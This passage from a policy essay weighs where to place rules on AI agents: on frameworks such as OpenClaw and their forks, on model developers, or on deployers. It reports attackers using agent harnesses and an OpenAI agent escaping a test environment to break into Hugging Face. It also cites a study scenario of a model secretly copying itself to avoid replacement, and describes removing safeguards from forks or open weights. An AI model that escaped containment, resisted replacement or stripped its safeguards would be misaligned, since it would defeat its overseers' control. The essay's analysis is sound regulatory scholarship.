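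OpenClaw accepts in its roadmap that people will also keep installing plug-ins from GitHub, private registries and files others send them, all outside ClawHub's control.

### What rivals and forks can undo

When OpenClaw was at most about a year old, researchers were already comparing it with Hermes Agent and ZeroClaw, two of the rivals tested in the performance studies. If its maintainers add a safeguard that users dislike, those users can switch to a rival. Liu lists OpenClaw, Hermes and several other harnesses under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change the code and publish the result. A developer could fork the code, delete the approval prompt in an afternoon and keep everything else.

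Most users wouldn't need a fork to remove the safeguards, because frameworks usually let users turn them off. OpenClaw's maintainers say they want to protect people without taking that choice away.

The owner of a fork has to maintain it. OpenClaw published nearly five security advisories a day between January and April. If the fork differs from the original by one deleted prompt, the owner can import most of the fixes automatically. The more it differs, the more fixes the owner has to adapt by hand. A neglected fork becomes steadily more dangerous to its users, though that may not matter to someone who plans to run it for a week.

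Very small harnesses don't need many of OpenClaw's safeguards because they lack the features those safeguards protect. The nineteen-line loop, for example, has no control page, so it could not have had the flaw that let attackers steal OpenClaw's tokens, and it has no plug-in store to poison. A small harness may be safer for a programmer who only wants to repair code inside a container, even though it would fail almost any checklist based on Liu's eight layers.

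Other people can also modify a framework to make it stricter. Kilo offers OpenClaw with commands blocked by default, and NVIDIA wraps it in a sandbox with a list of permitted connections. Both rely on the freedom to modify and republish the framework, which also allows others to remove its safeguards. A rule that restricted modified versions in general would also cover these stricter ones.

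## Working out who would evade a framework rule

A fork that drops the approval prompt weakens a rule only if people install the fork. Premise 3, that a rule on something anyone can rebuild does not bind its targets, assumes that everyone who could escape the rule will. But the shop's developer and a credit-card thief would face very different burdens in escaping it, and would gain very different things.

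### What escaping costs and what it gains

Default users, who install a framework and leave its settings alone, could evade a rule very easily, often by changing one setting, but they would have to know about the setting and want to change it. Bambauer (2012) makes a similar point about internet censorship. Most people use standard software and have little technical skill, so a government can keep most of them away from something with an imperfect block. With an agent, whether users turn off a safeguard also depends heavily on how annoying it is. Some users of OpenClaw and Claude Code switched off their approval prompts, but the shop's developer may never notice a sandbox around her project folder, so she has no reason to look for a way to turn it off.

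Firms that build their own harness, like most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, are in effect already outside a framework rule, though not by design. *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet* (Wu, 2017) distinguishes evasion, which relies on concealment or geography, from avoidance, which means staying outside the law's direct application. A firm with an in-house harness would at most be avoiding a framework rule, and doing so openly, so a regulator could still find it. An expensive rule might lead more firms to build their own. If Panchekha is right that one person can write a fairly full harness in a few months, a large company might well pay for that to avoid a costly certification, but it would be very unlikely to do so to avoid a sandbox that its own security staff want.

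Hobbyists might spend an evening modifying a framework, often for fun, to get an agent that works the way they like. They probably do little damage directly, since they mostly run these agents on their own machines with their own data. The forks they publish matter more, because any default user can download a version without prompts and get the same result. How many do so depends on whether they hear of the fork and trust a stranger to keep it patched.

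A determined attacker has the most to gain from removing a safeguard, because one that works could stop the whole operation. A penalty for removing it would do little to deter someone who is already committing fraud or espionage. Attackers can also get a harness for free. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), Google's threat analysts count the price of the best models and of computing power among the main barriers to attackers.

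Some attackers can't get around a framework rule by writing their own harness, because the agent they need belongs to the victim. The people who uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub needed other people's copies of OpenClaw. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also lists OpenClaw agents among the targets of opportunistic criminals. A check at the plug-in store or a sandbox on the victim's machine can work against these attackers whatever software they use. It therefore makes sense to count this harm under the default users whose agents it passed through.

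### A rough estimate of the harm avoided

A simple sum puts these differences together:

harm avoided = sum over all groups of (share of harm × share staying × reduction for those who stay)

A group's share of harm is the part of total harm that comes through its agents. The share staying is the part of that harm that comes from people who use a governed framework with its required safeguards switched on. Someone who keeps using OpenClaw but turns off the sandbox counts as having left. The reduction is how much harm the safeguards prevent.

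The numbers below are invented, and only two of the four groups appear, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Group | Share staying | Reduction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default users | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Attackers | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

If default users cause 90% of the harm and attackers 10%, the rule prevents 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.406, or about 41% of all harm. If default users cause 5% and attackers 95%, it prevents 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.032, or about 3%. The first result is almost thirteen times the second, even though the rule and each group's response to it are the same in both cases.

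Changing one input at a time shows which ones drive the result:

| Change | Harm avoided if default users cause 90% | Harm avoided if attackers cause 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 3% |
| Default users' reduction falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 20% | 2% |
| Default users' share staying falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | 27% | 2% |
| Attackers' share staying rises from 0.05 to 0.5 | 42% | 12% |

Premise 3 is about the share who stay, and its supporters usually have attackers in mind. When default users cause most of the harm, the share of attackers who stay hardly matters, since ten times as many staying adds only one percentage point to the total. The quality of the safeguard and whether ordinary people put up with it matter far more. When attackers cause most of the harm, the share of them who stay matters more than any other input in the table, but even if half stayed, which is implausible, the total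 would reach only 12%.

The calculation assumes that people who leave do as much harm as before. They could do more, for instance if they switch to a poorly maintained fork to avoid an irritating rule. If the tenth of default users who leave did twice as much harm, the 41% would fall to about 32%. A rule that prevents little harm could then even increase the total.

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm comes from ordinary users and how much from attackers. A single figure for all harm would not be much use, because accidents such as the deletion of the shop's order records come almost entirely from ordinary users, while break-ins at banks come almost entirely from attackers. A lawmaker would do better to do the calculation separately for each kind of harm, and might then find that the same sandbox rule is well worth having against accidents but nearly useless against break-ins.

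### Which harnesses attackers have used

A value of 0.05 for the share staying may look too low for attackers, because many of the attackers investigators have described used published software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, a published harness, to attack roughly 30 organisations, and broke into a handful. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group. The AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group also built its own layer on top of Claude Code to coordinate many copies of it, but this layer mostly joined existing parts together. Anthropic banned the group's accounts.

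By September 2026, according to Anthropic, this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and public attack frameworks offered much of the same tooling to anyone who downloaded them. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse and found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they coordinate agents and tools, and no longer in technical skill. That could seem a reason to limit access to good harnesses.

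Other investigators describe a similar mixture. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that several groups have used open-source frameworks made for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weak points. Some groups have experimented with harnesses they built themselves. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document real attacks using Cairn, an open-source penetration-testing framework. One criminal who used Cairn with two other open-source harnesses compromised at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 card records.

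Attackers also use general-purpose frameworks. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* describes a break-in, reportedly at Taiwanese government systems, in which the attackers took more than 2,500 personnel records. Their tool was built on Hermes and OpenClaw, neither of which was made for attacks.

These cases probably exaggerate how much attackers depend on published frameworks. Investigators often find an attacker by recognising a known tool or finding an exposed control panel, and Google's analysts note that published frameworks leave traces that make their use easier to detect. A private harness running an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine would leave less to recognise. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and says its 2026 cases are the most notable rather than typical misuse.

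Even if every attacker used published code, most would still count as evading a framework rule, because they can choose a framework made for attacks or run an ordinary one with the safeguards off. The rule would affect them much more if it could make the code unavailable, and a recent case gives some idea of how well that works.

ARTEX is a penetration-testing framework that an anonymous developer released in July 2026. After reports that criminals were using it, the developer took it off GitHub on 8 October. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* (2026) reports that in early November researchers at Check Point found 1,608 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers were using ARTEX against organisations in many sectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the software continues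 to spread through forks and a commercial version.

That figure overstates the number of criminals. Censys found 1,465 machines in a similar count, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). About 650 sat in two blocks of identical hosting, and only 155 also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat. Some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers. There is no count from before October to show whether the withdrawal slowed the spread, but it clearly didn't end it.

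For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to people who host copies of ARTEX. One told him that "deleting this repository would remove the maintained version and its fixes, not the capability". Another, the technology chief of a marketing company, had kept his copy online after someone who said they had been attacked with ARTEX asked him to take it down. Both copies are on GitHub, so a court could probably have them removed, but it is less clear whether that would be worth doing when so many other copies exist.

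### Lessig and Goldsmith on copyable code

Legal scholars argued over much the same question in the 1990s, when governments were first trying to regulate the internet. *The Limits in Open Code* (Lessig, 1999) starts from the idea that software controls what people can do online, so a government can regulate people indirectly by telling programmers what to build. Lessig argues that this works much better with closed code, because users can't easily see what is in it or change it. With open code, programmers can find the part the government required and replace it.

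His example is a request from the French government, which wanted Netscape to change the encryption in its web browser so that the authorities could read protected traffic. Netscape had opened the browser's source code, and reportedly answered that it could do very little. Even if it had added a French version of the encryption, users could have replaced it with the ordinary one.

Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998) is the usual answer to this kind of argument, though it was written a year earlier and against other people, who held that national governments could not regulate the internet at all. Goldsmith argues that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". It only has to make an activity hard or expensive enough to bring it under acceptable control. A government that can't reach a foreign publisher can still act on people and property at home, for example by penalising users,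 making internet providers screen content, or regulating software and hardware. *Cyberspace Sovereignty*, another article from that debate, adds that requiring changes to software and hardware is often the best way to make an activity harder or more expensive.

Lessig and Goldsmith disagree less than it seems. Lessig says outright that open code can be regulated, and thinks fairly small changes to the internet, such as digital certificates that prove who someone is, would give governments much more power over it. Goldsmith accepts that some people will always evade the rules. For the estimate, Lessig's argument is a reason to expect a low share to stay on open-source frameworks, and Goldsmith's is a reason to look at the total before calling a rule futile.

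Lessig's argument also depends on users disliking what the government requires. The change France requested would have exposed users to surveillance and given them nothing in return, so they had good reason to remove it. A sandbox, by contrast, protects the person who keeps it. So his argument is strong against a rule that makes agents report on their users, weaker against approval prompts, and weaker still against a sandbox that people seldom notice.

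Closed code can also become open by accident. Cisco Talos' *The democratisation of business email compromise fraud* mentions that Anthropic inadvertently leaked the source code of Claude Code. Anthropic quickly removed it, but users had already posted copies on GitHub.

### What happened with encryption source code

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software much like a weapon, and exporting it required a licence. Putting the source code on the internet counted as exporting it. The controls did not keep the code from foreigners who wanted it. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters later published PGP's source code in print, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

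The controls had a much larger effect on ordinary users. Netscape made a browser with strong encryption for the United States and a weak one for everybody else. Getting the strong version took extra steps, so many Americans used the weak one too. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to break a message protected by the weak version in eight days. The rule changed the default for millions of people who had never heard of it and made them less safe, while those who cared about encryption got around it, much as Goldsmith's argument would predict. In 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the controls, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys.

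The controls also faced a challenge under the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, a kind of limit Goldsmith had expressly left out of his argument. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), two of three appeals court judges held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. They found the licensing rules to be a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not provide proper court review. The ruling set no lasting precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing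 could take place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were justified. By then, people could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

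### DeCSS and the limits on banning publication

People who wanted a ban did better in the cases over DeCSS, a short program that unlocked the scrambled films on DVDs. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and others released it in 1999. US law prohibited distributing tools for breaking such locks, and the film studios sued the magazine *2600*, which had posted the code. The magazine argued that an injunction would be futile because copies were everywhere. The trial judge admitted that this troubled him but granted the injunction, partly because refusing would reward people for spreading a banned program as fast as they could. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld the injunction, including its ban on linking to copies elsewhere. The court agreed that code is speech but held that the law was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed.

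DeCSS remained easy to find after the ban. People printed it on T-shirts and turned it into a poem. In a separate California case, *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, an appeals court in 2004 threw out a trade-secret order against publishing the code because so many people had already published it. Companies found it harder to evade the law. 321 Studios, which sold a DVD-copying program, closed in 2004 after losing in court, and in 2009 a judge stopped RealNetworks from selling another. Determined people could still copy films, but for years shoppers in the United States could not easily buy a mainstream product that did it.

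More recent takedowns have had similar results. Van der Sar, in *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns*, reports that a French film industry group cited a Paris court order to have another 38 forks of a streaming site's code removed in November 2026, but a new copy was still online.

Under these US cases, a ban on publishing agent frameworks would be weak legally as well as practically. A general licensing scheme would closely resemble the one in *Bernstein*. A ban on publishing agent loops would cover the tutorial by Lieret and colleagues, and courts would probably ask why the government had to suppress so much harmless code to stop a few criminals. *Corley* offers more support for a narrow ban on a framework made for attacks, but DeCSS did only one thing, which the law already prohibited. Companies legitimately pay for what ARTEX does, and running it is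 a crime only when the person doing so has no permission to attack the target.

A rule on defaults is easier to defend because it leaves people free to publish an agent loop. It could still face a free-speech challenge, since it would make maintainers write or include code they might not want. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court could decide. The risk is probably lower if the rule applies only to finished programs that an organisation supplies to the public, not to source code that people post for others to read and adapt.

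## Placing the rule on the model

People who stop using a published framework still need a model. If the company that runs the model refuses their requests, neither the nineteen-line loop nor OpenClaw will work. Premise 4 builds on this dependence. Few companies can afford to train the best models, and a regulator can find all of those companies. A draft federal law from June 2026, for instance, would have covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model, one of the most powerful models of its time. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names five as examples: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

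That same month, the US government used this control point. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, US export restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June. Access returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. The government did not need to contact any framework maintainers, because agents in Claude Code and in home-made loops all depended on Anthropic's servers.

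But people can switch models as well as frameworks. OpenClaw's users can change to another company's model with one command, so during those weeks many of them could have used a slightly weaker agent. A rule on models has to cover nearly all the good ones to work as well as premise 4 suggests.

### Drawing the line by computing power

Most model laws need a way to pick out the powerful models before anyone has tested them, and many use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is:

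training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU AI Act would presume that a general-purpose model of this size poses a "systemic risk", because its threshold is 10^25 operations. The model would not reach the threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill whose July text sets it at 10^26 operations and also counts later stages of training.

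Developers know roughly how much computing they have bought, so the threshold is easy to apply. But it may not stay a good guide to which models are powerful. If a developer learns to train an equally strong model with a third of the computing, a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations takes about 7 × 10^25 and falls below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules based on training compute may quickly go out of date. They expect that even a regulator with the power to update the criteria could find it difficult to do so.

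The July text of the FRONTIER Act would handle this poorly. It lets the responsible official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover strong models trained with less computing. A company that had trained just one model above the threshold would still count as a frontier developer. But the safety plan the bill requires of large developers has to cover only their frontier models, and a newer, better model trained with less computing might not qualify as one.

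A lower threshold would catch more of the strong models, but also many older ones that pose little danger. Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on money. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, covers systems that took over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But training costs fall as methods improve, so a cost threshold can go out of date for the same reason as a compute threshold.

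Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models and systems, much as US law regulates banks and insurers whose risky products change quickly. The FRONTIER Act already partly does this. It defines a "large" developer as one that has over $50 million in revenue, has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Without the last condition, a company of that size would count as a large developer however little computing each of its models took. A small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would still fall outside the definition.

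### Watching accounts and turning harnesses away

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it. An agent's harness sends the log with every call, so even with the nineteen-line loop, the provider receives the task, every command the model proposed and the output of each one. Anthropic was able to ban the espionage group that used Claude Code because the group's work passed through Anthropic's servers.

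The provider still can't see what happens on the user's machine between calls. It may not know whether a person approved a command or whether the command ran in a sandbox. An attacker can also split a job among several accounts or several companies' models, so that each provider sees only a part that looks harmless. A security tester with permission to attack a system may send much the same requests as a criminal.

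Providers can also restrict which harnesses connect to their models, and Anthropic did so in 2026 for commercial reasons. It sells Claude by the token and through fixed-price subscriptions, which it intends for its own products. Some other harnesses, including OpenCode, let people sign in with a subscription by imitating Claude Code. In January, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, announced that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against this, and acknowledged that it had banned some accounts by mistake. In April, Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover use through third-party harnesses such as OpenClaw, though they could still pay for that use separately.

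Anthropic made other harnesses more expensive without shutting them out, and its aim was to limit heavy use at a flat price. A law could try to use the same power for safety, for instance by making providers refuse any harness that lacks a sandbox. But the provider sees only the messages a harness sends, and someone who writes their own loop can make it report a sandbox that doesn't exist. Checking the report would take something like hardware that can prove which software is running on the user's machine.

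It would also make providers judge their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, and a duty to reject unsafe harnesses would give them a pretext for rejecting good ones. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe sees a similar conflict of interest in the big labs' calls for safety laws. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the labs' concerns are genuine, but that cheaper rivals threaten their business.

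### Model rules that already cover the harness

Legal texts distinguish between regulating models and regulating harnesses less sharply than the argument against framework rules does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed in August 2024 and was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom a month later, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have applied to "covered model derivatives", which include a copy of a covered model "that has been combined with other software".

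If the shop's developer downloaded such a model and ran it in the nineteen-line loop, her agent would fit that description. A rented model is a harder case, because the copy stays on the provider's servers and only exchanges text with her laptop. But the bill also counted a copy as a derivative after most kinds of "post-training modification", which it defined to include "providing the model with access to tools or data". An agent loop gives a model this access, although a court might still have hesitated to call a rented model modified.

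The bill would have required nothing of her. It placed its duties on the "developer", meaning whoever first trained the model or spent heavily to fine-tune one. The developer had to plan tests for the risks of post-training modifications, including tools, and take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm. It also had to be able to shut down the derivatives under its own control and report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours, but these two duties did not cover an agent on somebody else's laptop.

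The bill therefore required the model's developer to anticipate the harness. But harm from a model combined with other software did not count unless the model had materially contributed to what the software could do. For example, if a criminal attached a ready-made attack program to a model and used the model only to write up the results, the developer would probably not have been responsible.

In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people were using them in high-risk settings. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, places duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have bound computing providers and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations for going further, with independent tests during training, development and deployment and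 a state power to order emergency shutdowns, as Random Lengths News reports in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about harnesses. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for model providers. Under its safety chapter, makers of the most powerful models should test them with up-to-date elicitation, meaning efforts to bring out what a model can do. This includes adjusting the scaffolding and tools, and the tests should at least match what relevant misusers could realistically achieve.

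Under the code, a company should also test its model in the way it expects the model to be used, with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. It bases that expectation on the products it plans and any it knows of that already use similar models. A company whose models are popular with OpenClaw users could hardly claim not to know about OpenClaw. But OpenClaw's maintainers have no obligations under this part of the code, even if they switch off a default that the model's developer relied on in its tests.

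*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three major proposals before Congress. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe no separate rules for agents in any of the proposals, but two come close to addressing them.

| Proposal | Main control on models | Where agents come in |
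|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or outside use | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | Only through the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations assess the largest developers, with no binding federal safety standards | The July text counts some acts by a model without meaningful human oversight as catastrophic risks |

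The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could affect harnesses a good deal. Suppose the shop's agent unexpectedly deletes a supplier's records as well as the shop's own. The supplier is a third party, so it might have a claim against the company that trained the model, even though a harness without a permission check carried out the command. A company facing such claims would have reason to train its models to be more careful in any harness. It might also stop serving harnesses it considers reckless.

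The FRONTIER Act resembles SB 1047. The Act counts offering a model for "combination with other software" as deploying it, and excludes harm from the combination if the model did not materially contribute. The dangers it lists include cyberattacks and thefts that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping the control of its developer or user. But the harm counts only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft bill sets similar thresholds, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and SB 1047's threshold for damage was $500 million.

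The shop's lost orders fall far below all of these figures, and the catastrophic-risk bills currently leave out most ordinary accidents with agents. The drafters chose that scope, and rules on the model could cover more. A model trained to ask before it deletes anything would be safer in every harness, including the nineteen-line loop, and a law could require tests for that too.

Two members of Congress have announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which deals with agents directly. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for organisations on tracking their agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, as WLRN explains in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Those guidelines would apply mainly to deployments. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also let states keep their own rules for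 deployers and users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### What a test before release can miss

The same model can score about ten points higher in a better harness, so a test in a poor one can make a dangerous model look safe. The harness may also change how the model behaves, apart from how capable it is. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises safety tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Such tests depend on the model's answers predicting its behaviour inside a harness, an assumption the paper calls scaffold-generalization.

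In one of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's examples, a model is told in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same position would instead see office chat about lunch, an email announcing the new version, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment instructions. It would have to notice what these meant for it, and it could act on them without anyone offering copying as an option. They also point to differences in how the agent interacts with its surroundings over time and how it processes information. They accept that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

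Moving a model from one harness to another is a smaller change than moving it from a questionnaire into an agent, but some of the same differences remain. One harness may lose an early instruction not to touch the customer database when it summarises the conversation, while another keeps it. After a refused command, one may stop and another may return the refusal to the model and let it look for a way around. A developer can test the model in several popular harnesses and in one with very few restrictions, but nobody can test it in every harness that users might later build.

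Retesting would help, but the law has to specify what triggers it. The FRONTIER Act treats "adding a new feature" to a model as a possible reason for a new risk assessment. That would cover a developer who gives its own model a new tool. It would be hard to apply when OpenClaw's maintainers turn off approval prompts by default, since they have not changed the model and its developer has not changed anything.

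Tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent running on two of the company's models, one an unreleased prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face and elsewhere. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests because the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A realistic test needs a harness with working tools, and the more realistic the test is, the more damage the agent can do if the sandbox fails.

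A rule that applies only after public release would come too late for cases like these. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably would not have covered the breach that prompted it. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally. One of its sponsors, Representative Sara Jacobs, referred to models that "break out of test environments" when her office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

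### When the weights are public

Account bans, terms of use and emergency suspensions all depend on the model running on a provider's servers. Once a developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), it loses these controls, and other people can train the model further to remove its refusals. If a government orders the developer to withdraw the model, existing copies keep working, as the copies of ARTEX did.

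A rule on the developer therefore has its full effect only up to the decision to publish a model's weights. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 federal bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a covered model, including by open-source release, unless they took part in a government evaluation programme. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so a developer would have had to consider what other people might do with the weights before releasing them.

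In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors, according to Tom's Hardware. If that is right, someone who uses an open-weight model to avoid every provider gives up only about four months of progress.

American law has limited power over that gap, because many of the open-weight models come from China. Even if Congress stopped US companies from publishing weights, the Chinese models would still be available. A US law could stop American companies from offering those models to customers, but it could not recall the copies on people's machines.

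Many users of open-weight models don't have suitable hardware, so they rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model. Companies of both kinds could check accounts much as Anthropic does. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' models. Running an agent takes far less computing. A rule for every company that rents out a suitable machine would cover many more businesses, and customers could look for a host abroad.

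### What a delay is worth

Supporters of model rules can accept all this and reply that a delay of a few months is still useful. Suppose a closed model with a new ability to find software flaws comes out on 1 January. A software company spends two months using it to find and fix flaws in its own products, and most customers take three more months to install the fixes, finishing around 1 June. If an open-weight model with the same ability comes out six months after the closed one, most customers will already have installed the fixes. If it comes out after four months, around 1 May, which is close to the gap Mozilla estimated, many of them may still be exposed.

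How much a delay helps therefore depends on how people use the time, and on how well the provider keeps attackers away from the closed model in the meantime. OpenClaw is a discouraging example of the first, because most of its exposed copies were probably still running old code ten days after its maintainers fixed a serious flaw. A model rule would do more good if the companies that maintain important software got early access to the model and their customers installed updates promptly.

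Delay can also give developers time to find problems in a model before they build on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, thinks slowing down is not enough.

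Limiting access can help even when it doesn't stop a determined person. A criminal who loses an account has to open another, pay for hardware or settle for an older model, and each of these takes time or money. Some will give up, and others will attack fewer targets. The rule also burdens honest users, because security testers and researchers have to prove who they are or wait for a model that criminals may soon be able to download.

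## Placing the rule on the deployment

The operator of an agent knows what the agent is for, what data it can read and what it may change, and most of the harm an agent can do depends on those facts. The company that runs the model often has to judge from the requests alone whether it is serving a security tester or a thief.

Suppose a hobbyist, a bank and a start-up each connect the same loop of about a hundred lines, like mini-SWE-agent, to a rented model. The hobbyist runs it on her laptop to sort family photos. The bank uses it to recommend which loan applications from private customers to accept. The start-up runs it on its own servers and sells it as an assistant that answers email and books appointments. If the model misreads a date, the hobbyist finds a photo in the wrong folder, but the bank could refuse somebody a mortgage, and the start-up's assistant could send the wrong date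 to hundreds of people.

A regulator would learn little about these differences from the code. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, observe that the vast majority of agents share a basic design. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects.

A rule on the deployment is also hard to escape by rewriting the software. If the law regulates how banks decide on loans, a bank gains nothing by replacing OpenClaw with its own loop, because the rule still covers its loan decisions. Regulators can also find the bank, fine it and revoke its licence. Premise 3 is therefore no objection to a rule on the bank, however easily people can rebuild the software.

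### How the EU AI Act covers agents without naming them

The EU AI Act has no category for agents, but the European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions cover them. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The hundred-line loop fits this definition once it has a model, because the model infers the next command and the shell carries it out.

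The Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as harmful manipulation, and reserves its most demanding duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside safety checks. The others are intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit.

The intended use is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This definition is hard to apply to an agent that can attempt almost anything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples promote such uses. The guidelines are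 not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law.

An operator can't avoid the high-risk label by dividing the work among several agents. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft treats linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one of the bank's agents gathered an applicant's records, another calculated a score and a third wrote the recommendation, the three would count as one high-risk system. Having an employee approve each loan would not remove the label either.

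The Act places its duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 89* applies whether or not the provider charges for the system. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. One organisation can be both.

### What each operator owes

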